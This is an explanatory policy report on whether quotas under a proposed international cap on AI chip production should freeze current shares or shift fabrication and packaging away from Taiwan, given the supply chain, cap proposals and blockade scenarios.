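# Using quota allocation to diversify AI chip production away from Taiwan

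## AI chip production, output caps and where the chips are made

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models; Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known example. Some researchers who fear that AI development will outrun human control have proposed an international agreement that would limit how many of these chips the world makes in a year (a production cap). Quotas would set how much of the capped total each producer or territory may make.

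The easiest way to set quotas is a share-based freeze, in which each producer or territory keeps the share of output it had in a base year. For AI chips, that would leave most production in Taiwan, which China claims as its own and a blockade or invasion could cut off from its customers. The alternative is to assign part of the quota to factories elsewhere. Neither approach has been tried, because no production cap on AI chips is in force. Governments have instead used tariff quotas to influence where companies make chips. Under a tariff quota, importers pay a low or zero duty on a set amount of goods and a higher duty on anything above it.

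### How companies make an accelerator

Nvidia accounts for the vast majority of AI chip designs, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Google, AMD and Amazon are the other large designers. All four companies are American, and none owns a factory that could make the chips.

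The designer therefore sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry prints the circuits layer by layer onto a wafer, a silicon disc that holds many chips, in a factory called a fab. The share of chips on a wafer that work, called the yield, largely determines what a working chip costs. Foundries group their manufacturing processes into generations, called nodes, and label them in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The newest nodes are called the leading edge. Most accelerators use nodes slightly older than the newest. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of a 4 nm process, Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 use 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 use 3 nm. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants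 support the 5 nm family on which most AI chips depend. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest layers.

A processor this fast needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because ordinary memory can't keep up with it. HBM is faster because its memory chips are stacked and the stack sits right beside the processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts three HBM producers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

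Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and mounts the assembly on a base. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. Many companies package and test ordinary chips for other firms, and *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) puts the share of that wider market held by firms from Taiwan and China at more than 70%.

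Finally, a contract manufacturer mounts the accelerators on boards and builds the boards into servers, with networking, power supply and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work in plants across several countries.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated these steps are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A single supplier scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. The packaging score is 90 squared, so it restates one estimate of one firm's market share and should not count as separate evidence for that share. The index also measures concentration by firm, whereas a territorial quota applies to where chips are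 made.

A territorial quota would have to specify which production step determines where a chip was made. Epoch AI estimates that the processor is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before shipment and that CoWoS packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before shipment, with the memory bought before packaging starts. Suppose TSMC makes an accelerator by joining a processor from a fab in Arizona with memory from South Korea, and does the packaging in Taiwan. The accelerator would count as American under a quota on processors and as Taiwanese under a quota on finished packages. In both cases, a blockade of Taiwan would stop its production.

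### Which steps are scarce

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of processor output at 3 to 5 nm. Most of the advanced wafers went into other products, including smartphone chips. Epoch concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

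Nobody outside the companies can observe these quantities directly, so Epoch built them up from indirect evidence:

- For wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue at each node by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up for TSMC's roughly 90% share of advanced fabrication. That gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers over the relevant twelve months.
- For packaging, it used analysts' figures for monthly CoWoS capacity, which rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The total for the window was 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.
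- For memory, it started from Micron's public estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

Epoch estimated unit sales by dividing revenue by assumed prices. It then converted those sales into wafers, packages and memory, using die sizes and yields that are partly guesses, and ran a simulation over the uncertain inputs. It left out whatever stocks Google and Amazon hold, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. These errors could move the 12% by a few points, but they are unlikely to close the gap with 90%.

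On Epoch's figures, 12% of supply is about 380,000 to 420,000 wafers a year, or 32,000 to 35,000 a month. Fabs outside Taiwan with that much capacity at 3 to 5 nm, and with TSMC's yields, could have made the processors for all of the four designers' accelerators in 2025. Moving that much production would be a big undertaking, but it is a small part of the leading-edge industry. Moving the packaging would mean moving almost all packaging capacity, because accelerators use nearly all of it. A quota that counted only processors could therefore shift a lot of fabrication while every accelerator still depended on TSMC for packaging.

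Epoch's calculation stops at 2025. Since then, wafers have probably become scarce, as packaging and memory already were, and accelerators may now take more than 12% of them, though none of the sources cited here gives a new percentage. In June 2026 TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) described a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity and attributed it to demand for AI. Three months later TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reported continued supply constraints in the advanced processes that AI processors use. CNews' *Крупнейший в мире производитель TSMC сократил выпуск 28-нм чипов на четверть* (2026) reports that shipments from TSMC's Fab 15A in Taichung fell from about 200,000 wafers a month at the start of the year to about 150,000 by June. It relays Taiwanese press reports that TSMC will re-equip the fab for 4 nm and convert some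 other 28 nm capacity to interposers. If the Taichung reports are right, TSMC is adding capacity in Taiwan at the kind of node that accelerators use.

### Taiwan's share of the leading edge

Sources often put Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking at either 92% or 68%. The figures differ mainly because they cover different chips and different years.

The 92% figure appears to come from data from about 2019 for nodes below 10 nm, though people still cite it as current. The 68% figure comes from the Taipei market research firm TrendForce and describes capacity in 2023. Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*, which reports on the original release, defines "advanced processes" as 16/14 nm and newer. That includes chips several generations older than the processor in any current accelerator, so the 68% figure is accurate for "advanced processes" but a poor guide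 to where AI chips are made.

TrendForce has covered the subject in *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023), in a March 2025 release (TrendForce (2025)), and in estimates reported in SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025).

| Taiwan's share of advanced capacity | Year it describes | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 2021 | estimate | TrendForce |
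| 68% | 2023 | estimate | Evertiq |
| 60% | 2027 | forecast of December 2023 | TrendForce |
| 58% | 2030 | forecast of March 2025 | TrendForce |
| 55% | 2030 | forecast of December 2025 | SemiMedia |

The last row is the newest estimate by territory, but it is a forecast and depends on construction plans that keep changing. Between March and December 2025, the forecast for the United States in 2030 rose from 22% to 28%. All five figures are shares of capacity, meaning what the fabs could make. A base-year freeze would more likely use output, and shares of output differ from shares of capacity whenever some fabs run full and others do not.

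People often quote TSMC's market share as if it were Taiwan's. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the company's share of the pure-play foundry market, which includes old and new nodes and TSMC's fabs both in Taiwan and abroad. Epoch AI and MIRI both put TSMC's share of advanced logic alone at around 90%. This figure is the most useful for accelerators because it covers roughly the right chips, but it is also a share for the company rather than for Taiwan. TSMC still does most of its advanced work in Taiwan, despite its newer fabs in Arizona and Japan, so Taiwan's share of the processors inside accelerators is probably below 90% and well above 68%. The published estimates do not include a measured figure for 2026.

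The choice of node can greatly change Taiwan's measured share of production. According to TechInsights, Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was expected only in the third. A count of 2 nm products on sale in that first quarter would have put Taiwan's share at zero. That count would be a poor basis for a quota, but negotiators who want a particular result could shift the allocation considerably through their choice of base year and node definition.

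### Proposals to cap output

AI chip production caps have been proposed but never implemented, and few proposals include them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two, one of which Koopmanschap co-authored. More of the eight would track production, with inspectors counting chips but not limiting them. Other schemes restrict who may receive chips. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, would have its members withhold the most advanced AI chips from states that do not comply with international safeguards, but would not limit the number of chips.

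*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out the more detailed of the two cap proposals, the "Pause Button" plan. Authorities would first define which chips are covered, by computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results. Countries or blocs, such as the US, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would then allot production quotas to the makers in their territory, and an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance" would coordinate them. Makers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. A maker that exceeded its quota could be fined, or lose its licence or its access to lithography machines and design software. Makers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would check against factory output and shipping records.

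Al Ramiah and colleagues name two models for the quotas. The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimates the legitimate need for controlled drugs each year and divides it among manufacturers, while the members of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, bargain with one another over output. A chip quota could follow the drug model within a country, but between countries it would presumably look more like OPEC, with every government arguing for its own fabs. The plan covers how each government would divide its share among manufacturers. It gives no rule for dividing the world total among governments, although where the chips are made depends on that division.

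MIRI's draft treaty instead lets monitored production continue and stops production at any facility that inspectors cannot track. It also lets the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap the world's annual output of AI chips. The cap should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. It is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips, or building up the capacity to make them, and then leaving the agreement with a head start. If monitoring proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would fall back on banning all new AI chips, even though the world would lose whatever good those chips could have done.

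*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier MIRI paper (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), mentions a cap only as an example, saying that inspectors might check that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips. It rates the technical readiness of such inspections as medium, meaning they still need significant work. It rates verifiable fab shutdowns as high, since satellite images and electricity use can show that a fab has shut down. That difference favours the paper's other option, a complete moratorium on making AI chips, over any cap that lets fabs run at a limited rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspecting a working fab would involve people on site, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, to confirm the claimed capacity and catch unauthorised production.

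Given Epoch's 12% figure, most wafers at 3 to 5 nm are not for AI chips, so an inspector at the fab has to tell AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues consider this easy because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But manufacturers only add the memory at the packaging step, so counting chips there would be simpler than counting wafers.

Neither of the two cap proposals assigns quota by location to spread production out, though someone may have published such a scheme elsewhere. MIRI's draft presumes approval for chip transfers between member states, but requires the consensus of the Executive Council for each transfer of chipmaking equipment. A new fab outside Taiwan needs new equipment, so under the current draft either China or the United States could veto it.

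Taiwan would need a special arrangement because many states, most notably China, do not recognise it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest one similar to its arrangement for nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In that case Taiwan accepted inspections and limits, whereas a cap on chip production would also allocate valuable production rights. The draft does not settle who would negotiate Taiwan's share of them.

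## Freezing today's production shares

Under a share-based freeze, each territory's quota equals its share of world output in the base year multiplied by the cap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cap is 100 units a year and that Taiwan made 90% of the world's AI chips in the base year. Taiwan may then make 90 units a year, and all other places may make 10 between them. If the parties later raise the cap to 120, the quotas become 108 and 12, because the shares stay the same until the parties renegotiate them.

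### What would have happened without the freeze

Freezing production shares prevents the shifts that would happen in an uncapped market. Suppose that without a cap, output would have grown to 130 units in Taiwan and 60 elsewhere. Taiwan would be making far more chips than before, but its share would have fallen to 68%, whereas the freeze holds it at 90%.

| Illustration | Taiwan | Elsewhere | World | Taiwan's share |
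|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Later year, no cap | 130 | 60 | 190 | 68% |
| Later year, flat cap, frozen shares | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Later year, flat cap, Taiwan's share cut to 68% | 68 | 32 | 100 | 68% |

If a blockade then cut off Taiwan, the world would still have up to 60 units a year without a cap, but at most 10 with production shares frozen.

Real shares are moving in the same direction as in the illustration, though more slowly on some estimates. OECD's *The chip landscape* counts fab capacity by location, using data up to September 2025. For logic chips below 20 nm, fabs in Taiwan could start the equivalent of 1.55 million eight-inch wafers a month, compared with 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Companies were planning or building capacity for another 0.62 million in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. If they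 finish all of it, Taiwan will go from about 1.8 times American capacity to about 1.4 times. Much of this capacity is at nodes too old for current accelerators, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its speed.

Taiwan's economics ministry expects a slower change at the newest nodes. It forecasts that Taiwan will have about 85% of production below 5 nm in 2030 and the United States 15%, shifting to roughly 80% and 20% by 2036, according to a Commercial Times report relayed by TrendForce (2026). Those shares leave nothing for Samsung's fabs in South Korea, so the estimate probably covers TSMC alone. UDN's *龔明鑫：台積電2035年全球產能 台灣仍占7至8成* reports that economics minister Kung Ming-hsin expects Taiwan to have 70–80% of TSMC's worldwide capacity in 2035. Kung was responding to President Trump's claim that the United States would soon have 50% of the world's chip capacity.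 Both men have reasons to favor their own figures, but even Kung's ministry expects the American share to rise.

Under a freeze on AI chips, companies could still build fabs abroad for phone and computer processors, and in an emergency the parties could let those fabs switch to accelerators. Little packaging capacity could be switched in the same way, because accelerators already use nearly all of it. A territory with 10% of the accelerator quota would therefore have little reason to build much more than 10% of the packaging capacity. As a result, the freeze would hinder diversification most in packaging, where Taiwan's position is already strongest.

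### Growth abroad under a flat cap

Without a cap, Taiwan's share falls to 68% while its output rises by 40 units. Under a flat cap, the same fall in share cuts Taiwan's output by 22 units, because every unit added abroad must be taken from Taiwan's quota.

This would be a serious problem in Taipei. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said he wants 40% of leading-edge chipmaking in the United States before the administration leaves office. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that moving 40% of the island's capacity there was "impossible", according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026), which cites Reuters. She didn't object to building abroad as long as investment in Taiwan keeps growing too. Kung made a similar point in July, telling reporters that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and that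 the United States would never build as many (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Companies can meet Cheng's condition today because demand is growing fast enough to fill new fabs in both places, but they couldn't under a flat cap, at least for AI chips.

A rising cap would help reduce Taiwan's share without cutting its production. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI allows for modest expansion. If the cap grew 5% a year, it would rise from 100 to 132 units in about six years. If all the new quota went elsewhere, Taiwan would keep its 90 units while its share fell from 90% to 68%. If shares were frozen, Taiwan would get about 29 of the 32 extra units.

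### Company shares and territory shares

The formula works equally well for companies as for territories, but the results can be very different. Suppose TSMC holds the 90 units. It could make 60 of them in Taiwan and 30 in Arizona, and Taiwan's share of world output would drop to 60% with no change to the quotas. If Taiwan held the 90 units as a territory, TSMC's Arizona fabs would have to draw on the American quota, and shifting production there would take a deal between governments. TSMC could start using a company quota this way fairly soon, because it already makes chips in Arizona, with yields that it calls comparable to those in Taiwan, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. Moving to places where it has no fab would be slow. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to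 reach mass production, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) reports. A company quota would also allow TSMC to move without requiring it to, and the company might decide that staying is cheaper. Taipei might also refuse, since it reviews TSMC's plans abroad and had to approve the 3 nm plan for Japan. A freeze on company shares would also hold back TSMC's competitors. Samsung and Intel could expand only as fast as the cap, even if they had good fabs in places that a diversification policy would favour.

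### The case for a freeze

A freeze is simple to negotiate, which is its most obvious advantage. The parties need production records for one year and a single number for the cap. They don't have to forecast demand or decide which countries deserve a chip industry. A partial precedent is SALT I, the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of strategic ballistic missile launchers. But each superpower already had a large arsenal, whereas frozen chip shares would leave nearly every country dependent on Taiwan.

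The negotiation would probably get harder once it reached the base year. According to van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, TrendForce's 68% share for Taiwan becomes 80% if only processes that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography count. With a cap of 100, the choice of definition moves 12 units a year for as long as the agreement lasts. The choice of year also matters, because TSMC plans to start commercial production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027 and at its second Japanese fab in 2028. A 2026 base year would give neither of them any quota, so Washington and Tokyo would presumably ask for a later year or an exception. Chipmakers who saw a freeze coming would also have a reason to make as many AI chips as they could before the count, even though the agreement is meant to limit them.

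China might be the biggest obstacle. It has an emerging domestic supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and a freeze would hold it to the small share it had in the base year. The United States might like that, but the draft treaty needs both countries, and China would have to agree to make permanent the kind of limits that American export controls now impose on it.

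A second advantage is speed. A freeze needs no new fabs, so it could begin as soon as inspectors were in place. By Wei's figures, a new fab would take three to five years to contribute anything.

The third advantage is that inspectors would have few sites to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that inspectors could either look for data centres or track chips from the factory onwards. Looking for data centres may fail, because a state could split a large training run across many small sites. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs are needed to make AI chips. If inspectors count every chip as it leaves the factory, they have much less need to search for hidden ones later.

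Concentration also makes production easier to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt as the fallback if tracking fails, and consider it feasible because so few companies and plants are involved. MIRI researchers make the same argument in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate the supply chain, so a secret supply chain is unlikely to appear while inspectors are watching the known one.

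All of this describes how concentrated production is now. None of these authors argues that it should stay in Taiwan, or compares Taiwan with an equally small number of sites spread over three or four countries. *Mechanisms to Verify* comes closest. It recommends early work to "centralize and track" the chip supply chain, but the steps it suggests are stronger export controls and better information about suppliers.

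### Chips, equipment and withdrawal

MIRI's other argument concerns states that leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues would restrict transfers of chipmaking equipment more tightly than transfers of chips because the equipment stays useful for much longer. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a state that bought equipment and then withdrew could make new chips for many years. Scher and colleagues are especially worried that a country might join, build up a supply chain while it enjoyed the benefits of membership, and then leave. The Executive Council would therefore judge each equipment sale by the risk that the buyer diverts the equipment and the risk that it withdraws.

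This is a real argument for a freeze, though its force depends a good deal on which countries would receive the equipment.

### How many sites would diversification add?

Using quotas to move production away from Taiwan would probably not add many sites to inspect, compared with a freeze. A fab that can make AI processors needs inspection whether or not it has a quota, because inspectors have to check that it isn't making more than it declares. TSMC's Arizona site, for example, would need inspectors even under a freeze that gave it no quota. The only extra sites would be those that companies would not have built anyway. These are more likely to be advanced packaging plants than fabs, because demand for other chips would still give companies reasons to build fabs outside Taiwan but hardly any reason to build advanced packaging plants there.

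The volumes are also small. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the four largest designers' accelerators took about 72,000 to 79,000 wafers a month in 2025, measured in the eight-inch equivalents that the OECD uses. The OECD puts the capacity of the average advanced-logic fab at 72,000. One average fab could therefore have produced roughly all of the processors if it ran the right process and made nothing else, and moving 30% of them abroad would take about a third of such a fab. Demand has grown since then, perhaps a lot, but even at three times the 2025 volume, 30% would fill about one average fab. Each host country would want its own plants, and the processes differ, so a handful of fabs and a few packaging plants seems a more realistic guess than one of each.

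Existing inspectorates cover far more sites than that. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and states have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Scher and colleagues. The OECD counts 48 fabs in the world that can make logic chips below 20 nm, many of them too old for current accelerators. An inspectorate that covered all 48, plus the packaging and memory plants, would still have far fewer sites to monitor than the nuclear agency. But a leading-edge fab that makes phone and AI processors side by side may need closer attention than a typical nuclear site. More locations also mean more shipments to track, such as processors flown from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. This extra monitoring looks manageable compared with the harm of losing most of the world's supply.

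### Would the new sites be in member states?

The most likely hosts are the United States, Japan, South Korea and perhaps Germany. The United States would be a founding member under MIRI's draft. The others are American allies, and an agreement of this kind seems unlikely to go ahead without them. Diversion to a non-member therefore seems a fairly small risk.

The risk that a country will withdraw from the agreement is harder to dismiss, especially for the United States. The agreement exists largely to give Washington and Beijing confidence in each other, and a fab in Arizona would keep running if the United States withdrew. To Beijing, moving quota from Taiwan to Arizona would look like giving its main rival the means to leave. China could block the move by vetoing the equipment transfers. Fabs in Japan or Germany might worry it less. But a freeze also carries a withdrawal risk. It leaves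 most production on an island that China claims, so China could quit the agreement and cut off everyone else's supply without acquiring any new equipment.

A withdrawing state with one fab would still need high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging, and equipment and materials from abroad, and the other members could refuse to supply them. Negotiators could keep the withdrawal risk low by making sure that no country had every step of production, but this would defeat much of the purpose of diversifying. An Arizona fab that sends its processors to Taiwan for packaging is little use during a blockade, but one with packaging and memory nearby is much better able to keep producing after a withdrawal. Anyone designing a quota for fabs outside Taiwan therefore has to decide whether to worry more about a blockade or a withdrawal. Spreading the steps among several allied countries might be a reasonable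 compromise, since together they could keep producing without Taiwan, while any one of them that withdrew would lose the others' help.

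## A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

China could interrupt Taiwan's chip exports in several ways. In a customs quarantine, its coast guard would make ships and aircraft bound for the island submit to inspection. In a blockade, its armed forces would keep most traffic out by force. An invasion would add missile strikes and a landing, and would almost certainly include a blockade. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), which reports on 26 blockade war games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses "blockade" more broadly to mean any Chinese effort to stop shipping, even one that involves only coast guard boardings.

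### Customs inspections

A quarantine might barely affect chip output, or it might stop production within weeks. Bloomberg Economics (2026) describes a version in which China declares the air and waters around Taiwan subject to Chinese customs law and inspects selected ships. If Taipei complied, fuel would keep arriving and the fabs would keep running, though China could still hold up particular cargoes, such as incoming spare parts for a fab or outgoing accelerators. If Taipei refused, Chinese crews might start seizing ships. In the CSIS scenario, commercial traffic to Taiwan stops after several ships are seized, because ordinary shipping companies won't take the risk.

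A quarantine is also the easiest of the three to break. In the war games, Taiwan's own forces could defeat the Chinese coast guard and maritime militia. In one scenario in the German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, US warships escort merchant ships through a quarantine of several weeks without incident. Taiwan did much worse in the war games once China used its military. Without American intervention, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for the island.

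### Fuel and electricity

A blockade would probably stop the fabs by cutting off their electricity. Taiwan imports around 96% of its energy (Wright and Lin, *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September*, 2026). Natural gas generates 47.7% of its electricity (聯合新聞網, *中東戰事升溫衝擊我能源韌性…我改自美國進口LNG已達25%*, 2026), and ships bring nearly all of that gas to three terminals.

The legal minimum for gas stocks is 11 days' supply, and Taipei Times (2026) reports that the government plans to raise it to 14 days in 2027. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin told legislators that actual stocks had stayed above 12 days since fighting began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026, according to Taiwan News. The US Energy Information Administration's *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026) gives 10 to 11 days, but its source is an article from May 2024.

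In the war games, gas ran out after about 10 days, coal after 7 weeks and oil after 20 weeks, unless ships got through with more. The oil would do little to keep the fabs running, because it produces only about 1% of Taiwan's electricity. Gas and coal together produced more than 80% in 2024. Taiwan has since closed its last nuclear plant, so once the coal ran out it would depend mainly on wind, solar and hydropower, which supplied about 12% in 2024. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* says that in the most likely blockade scenarios China would also bombard the stockpiles.

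CSIS concluded that Taiwan's electricity production might drop to 20% of its normal level in a blockade, which would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking (Defense News, *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns*, 2025). The government could try to supply the fabs first, but TSMC alone used 6.4% of Taiwan's electricity in 2021 (Global Taiwan Institute, *Taiwan's Electrical Grid and the Need for Greater System Resilience*, 2023). That would be nearly a third of the remaining supply, and TSMC's consumption has probably grown since. A government under siege seems very unlikely to give that much power to one exporter, especially one that could not ship its products.

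In another game, enough fuel arrived to meet most of Taiwan's demand for electricity. Taiwan had hardened its grid in that game, the United States fought more aggressively and plenty of merchant ships were available. In most of the games with American intervention, convoys kept Taiwan supplied, though often with heavy losses.

Taiwan has recently shown that it can replace a foreign supplier quickly. The war in Iran cut off gas from Qatar, which had supplied about a third of Taiwan's gas imports. Within days the government had secured 20 of the 22 cargoes it needed for March and April (Tseng and Lin 2026, *Taiwan's natural gas supply sufficient through April, minister says*). By July the United States had replaced Qatar as the second-largest supplier. Taiwanese officials also expected to get helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, from Australia and the United States. Taiwan could do this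 because its ports stayed open, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would cope with a blockade.

Planes couldn't bring in enough fuel to run Taiwan's power stations. Cancian finds that an airlift could carry only a small percentage of Taiwan's normal daily deliveries. Finished accelerators are light, so a few flights might carry out those already in the warehouse, if China let the planes through. Planes could also bring in memory and some spare parts.

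### Physical damage and disabled machines

An invasion could destroy the fabs as well as halt production. Bloomberg Economics expects China to open with massive missile strikes. Taiwan is so densely built that many military targets are near factories, and Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to fabs may be unavoidable even if the missiles are accurate. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Mickle, reports that much of the industry is in Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to an amphibious landing. Cyberattacks or severed undersea cables could cut off even undamaged fabs, and engineers might refuse to come to work.

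Someone might deliberately disable the chipmaking machines during an invasion, and Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML could switch off its lithography machines in Taiwan remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that a captured fab would not run because it depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software. TSMC has an interest in saying this, but the dependence is real, and a long blockade would cut the same links even without an invasion.

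### What the loss estimates assume

The forecast that US output would fall by 11% comes from a confidential study that the consulting firm McKinsey wrote in 2022 for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby. McKinsey estimated that if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan, the United States would lose $2.5 trillion and China $2.8 trillion. Mickle reviewed the study, but the association has not published it, so outsiders can't check the method.

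Bloomberg Economics, which explains its method, estimated the cost of a war at about $10 trillion in *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* and at $10.6 trillion in its February 2026 update. The figures below are changes in gross domestic product (GDP) in the first year.

| Estimate | Scenario | World | US | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2022, reported by Mickle | No chips from Taiwan | not reported | −11% | −16% | not reported |
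| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the US and China | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | −40% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | −12.5% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Higher tensions, no major crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% | not reported |

The Bloomberg model adds up the damage from lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. For chips, it assumes that losing Taiwan removes 62% of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. It then assumes that factories cut output roughly in line with their chip supply. In a blockade, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, the declines outside China reach 75% and 65%, because China stops its own chip exports and fabs elsewhere lose Taiwanese materials and packaging. The 40% loss for Taiwan is an assumption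 based on other modern wars rather than a result of the model.

Bloomberg's blockade scenario is the closest match to McKinsey's question, but McKinsey's estimated loss for the United States is more than three times as large, possibly because McKinsey assumed more factories would stop completely when a single chip was missing. Bloomberg estimates that the global loss from a war would exceed 15%, instead of 9.6%, if every chip-dependent industry halted. The two also disagree about how long chip stocks would last. McKinsey thought many of the biggest US technology companies could operate for several months on the chips they had, while Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks. McKinsey's 11% is therefore plausible as a bad case but is a poor central estimate.

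For accelerators, even Bloomberg's 62% is too low, because nearly all of them depend on packaging in Taiwan.

Both Bloomberg scenarios last a year, mainly to make them easier to compare. Bloomberg thinks a war would more plausibly last a few months, and a blockade would end well before a year was up. Recovery could take much longer than the fighting. If the fabs survived but had stood idle, restarting exports could take months. If they were destroyed, C.C. Wei's figures for a new fab imply that replacing them would take three to five years, and those are peacetime figures for a company with its engineers and suppliers intact. A one-year estimate therefore leaves out most of the loss from destroyed fabs.

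### How likely is an attack?

American officials gave the most alarming estimates. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan would appear "in the next six years", or by 2027. In 2023 the heads of the CIA and national intelligence gave technology executives a similar date in a secret briefing. Many defence planners doubted that China could move so soon. The date also referred to when Xi Jinping wanted his army to be ready, not necessarily to when it would attack.

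Bloomberg Economics considers rising tensions without a major crisis the most likely of its five scenarios for the next five years. It considers both a war and a total blockade unlikely for now, but expects the risk of war to grow as China's forces improve. Cancian calls war "unlikely" but "not impossible", and the CSIS project takes no position on the likelihood of Chinese military action.

None of these people gives a percentage. "Unlikely" could mean 2% or 20%, and the difference matters to a government deciding how much to pay for fabs elsewhere. A fab started now would contribute little before about 2030 and might then run for decades, so the relevant risk is the total chance of an attack over those decades. As an illustration, a 1% chance each year would add up to about 18% over twenty years.

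### What a capped supply would lose

A blockade would cut off new chips from Taiwan, including replacements for old ones, but the accelerators already in data centres could keep running. Suppose the cap has stood at 100 units a year for some time and a chip lasts five years. There are then 500 units in use, and each year 100 new ones replace 100 that wear out. Taiwan makes 90 of the new units under a freeze, or 68 if the parties have moved some quota elsewhere.

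| Illustration: units in use after an outage | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan has 90% of the quota | 410 | 320 | 140 |
| Taiwan has 68% of the quota | 432 | 364 | 228 |
| All packaging is in Taiwan | 400 | 300 | 100 |

After a one-year outage, moving the quota has saved only 22 of 500 units. After four years, it has saved 88, and the world has over 60% more chips than under the freeze. So the main reason to diversify is the risk that a war destroys the fabs, rather than the risk of a short blockade. Moving the quota saves nothing if all packaging stays in Taiwan. In all three cases, owners could reduce the loss by running old chips for longer.

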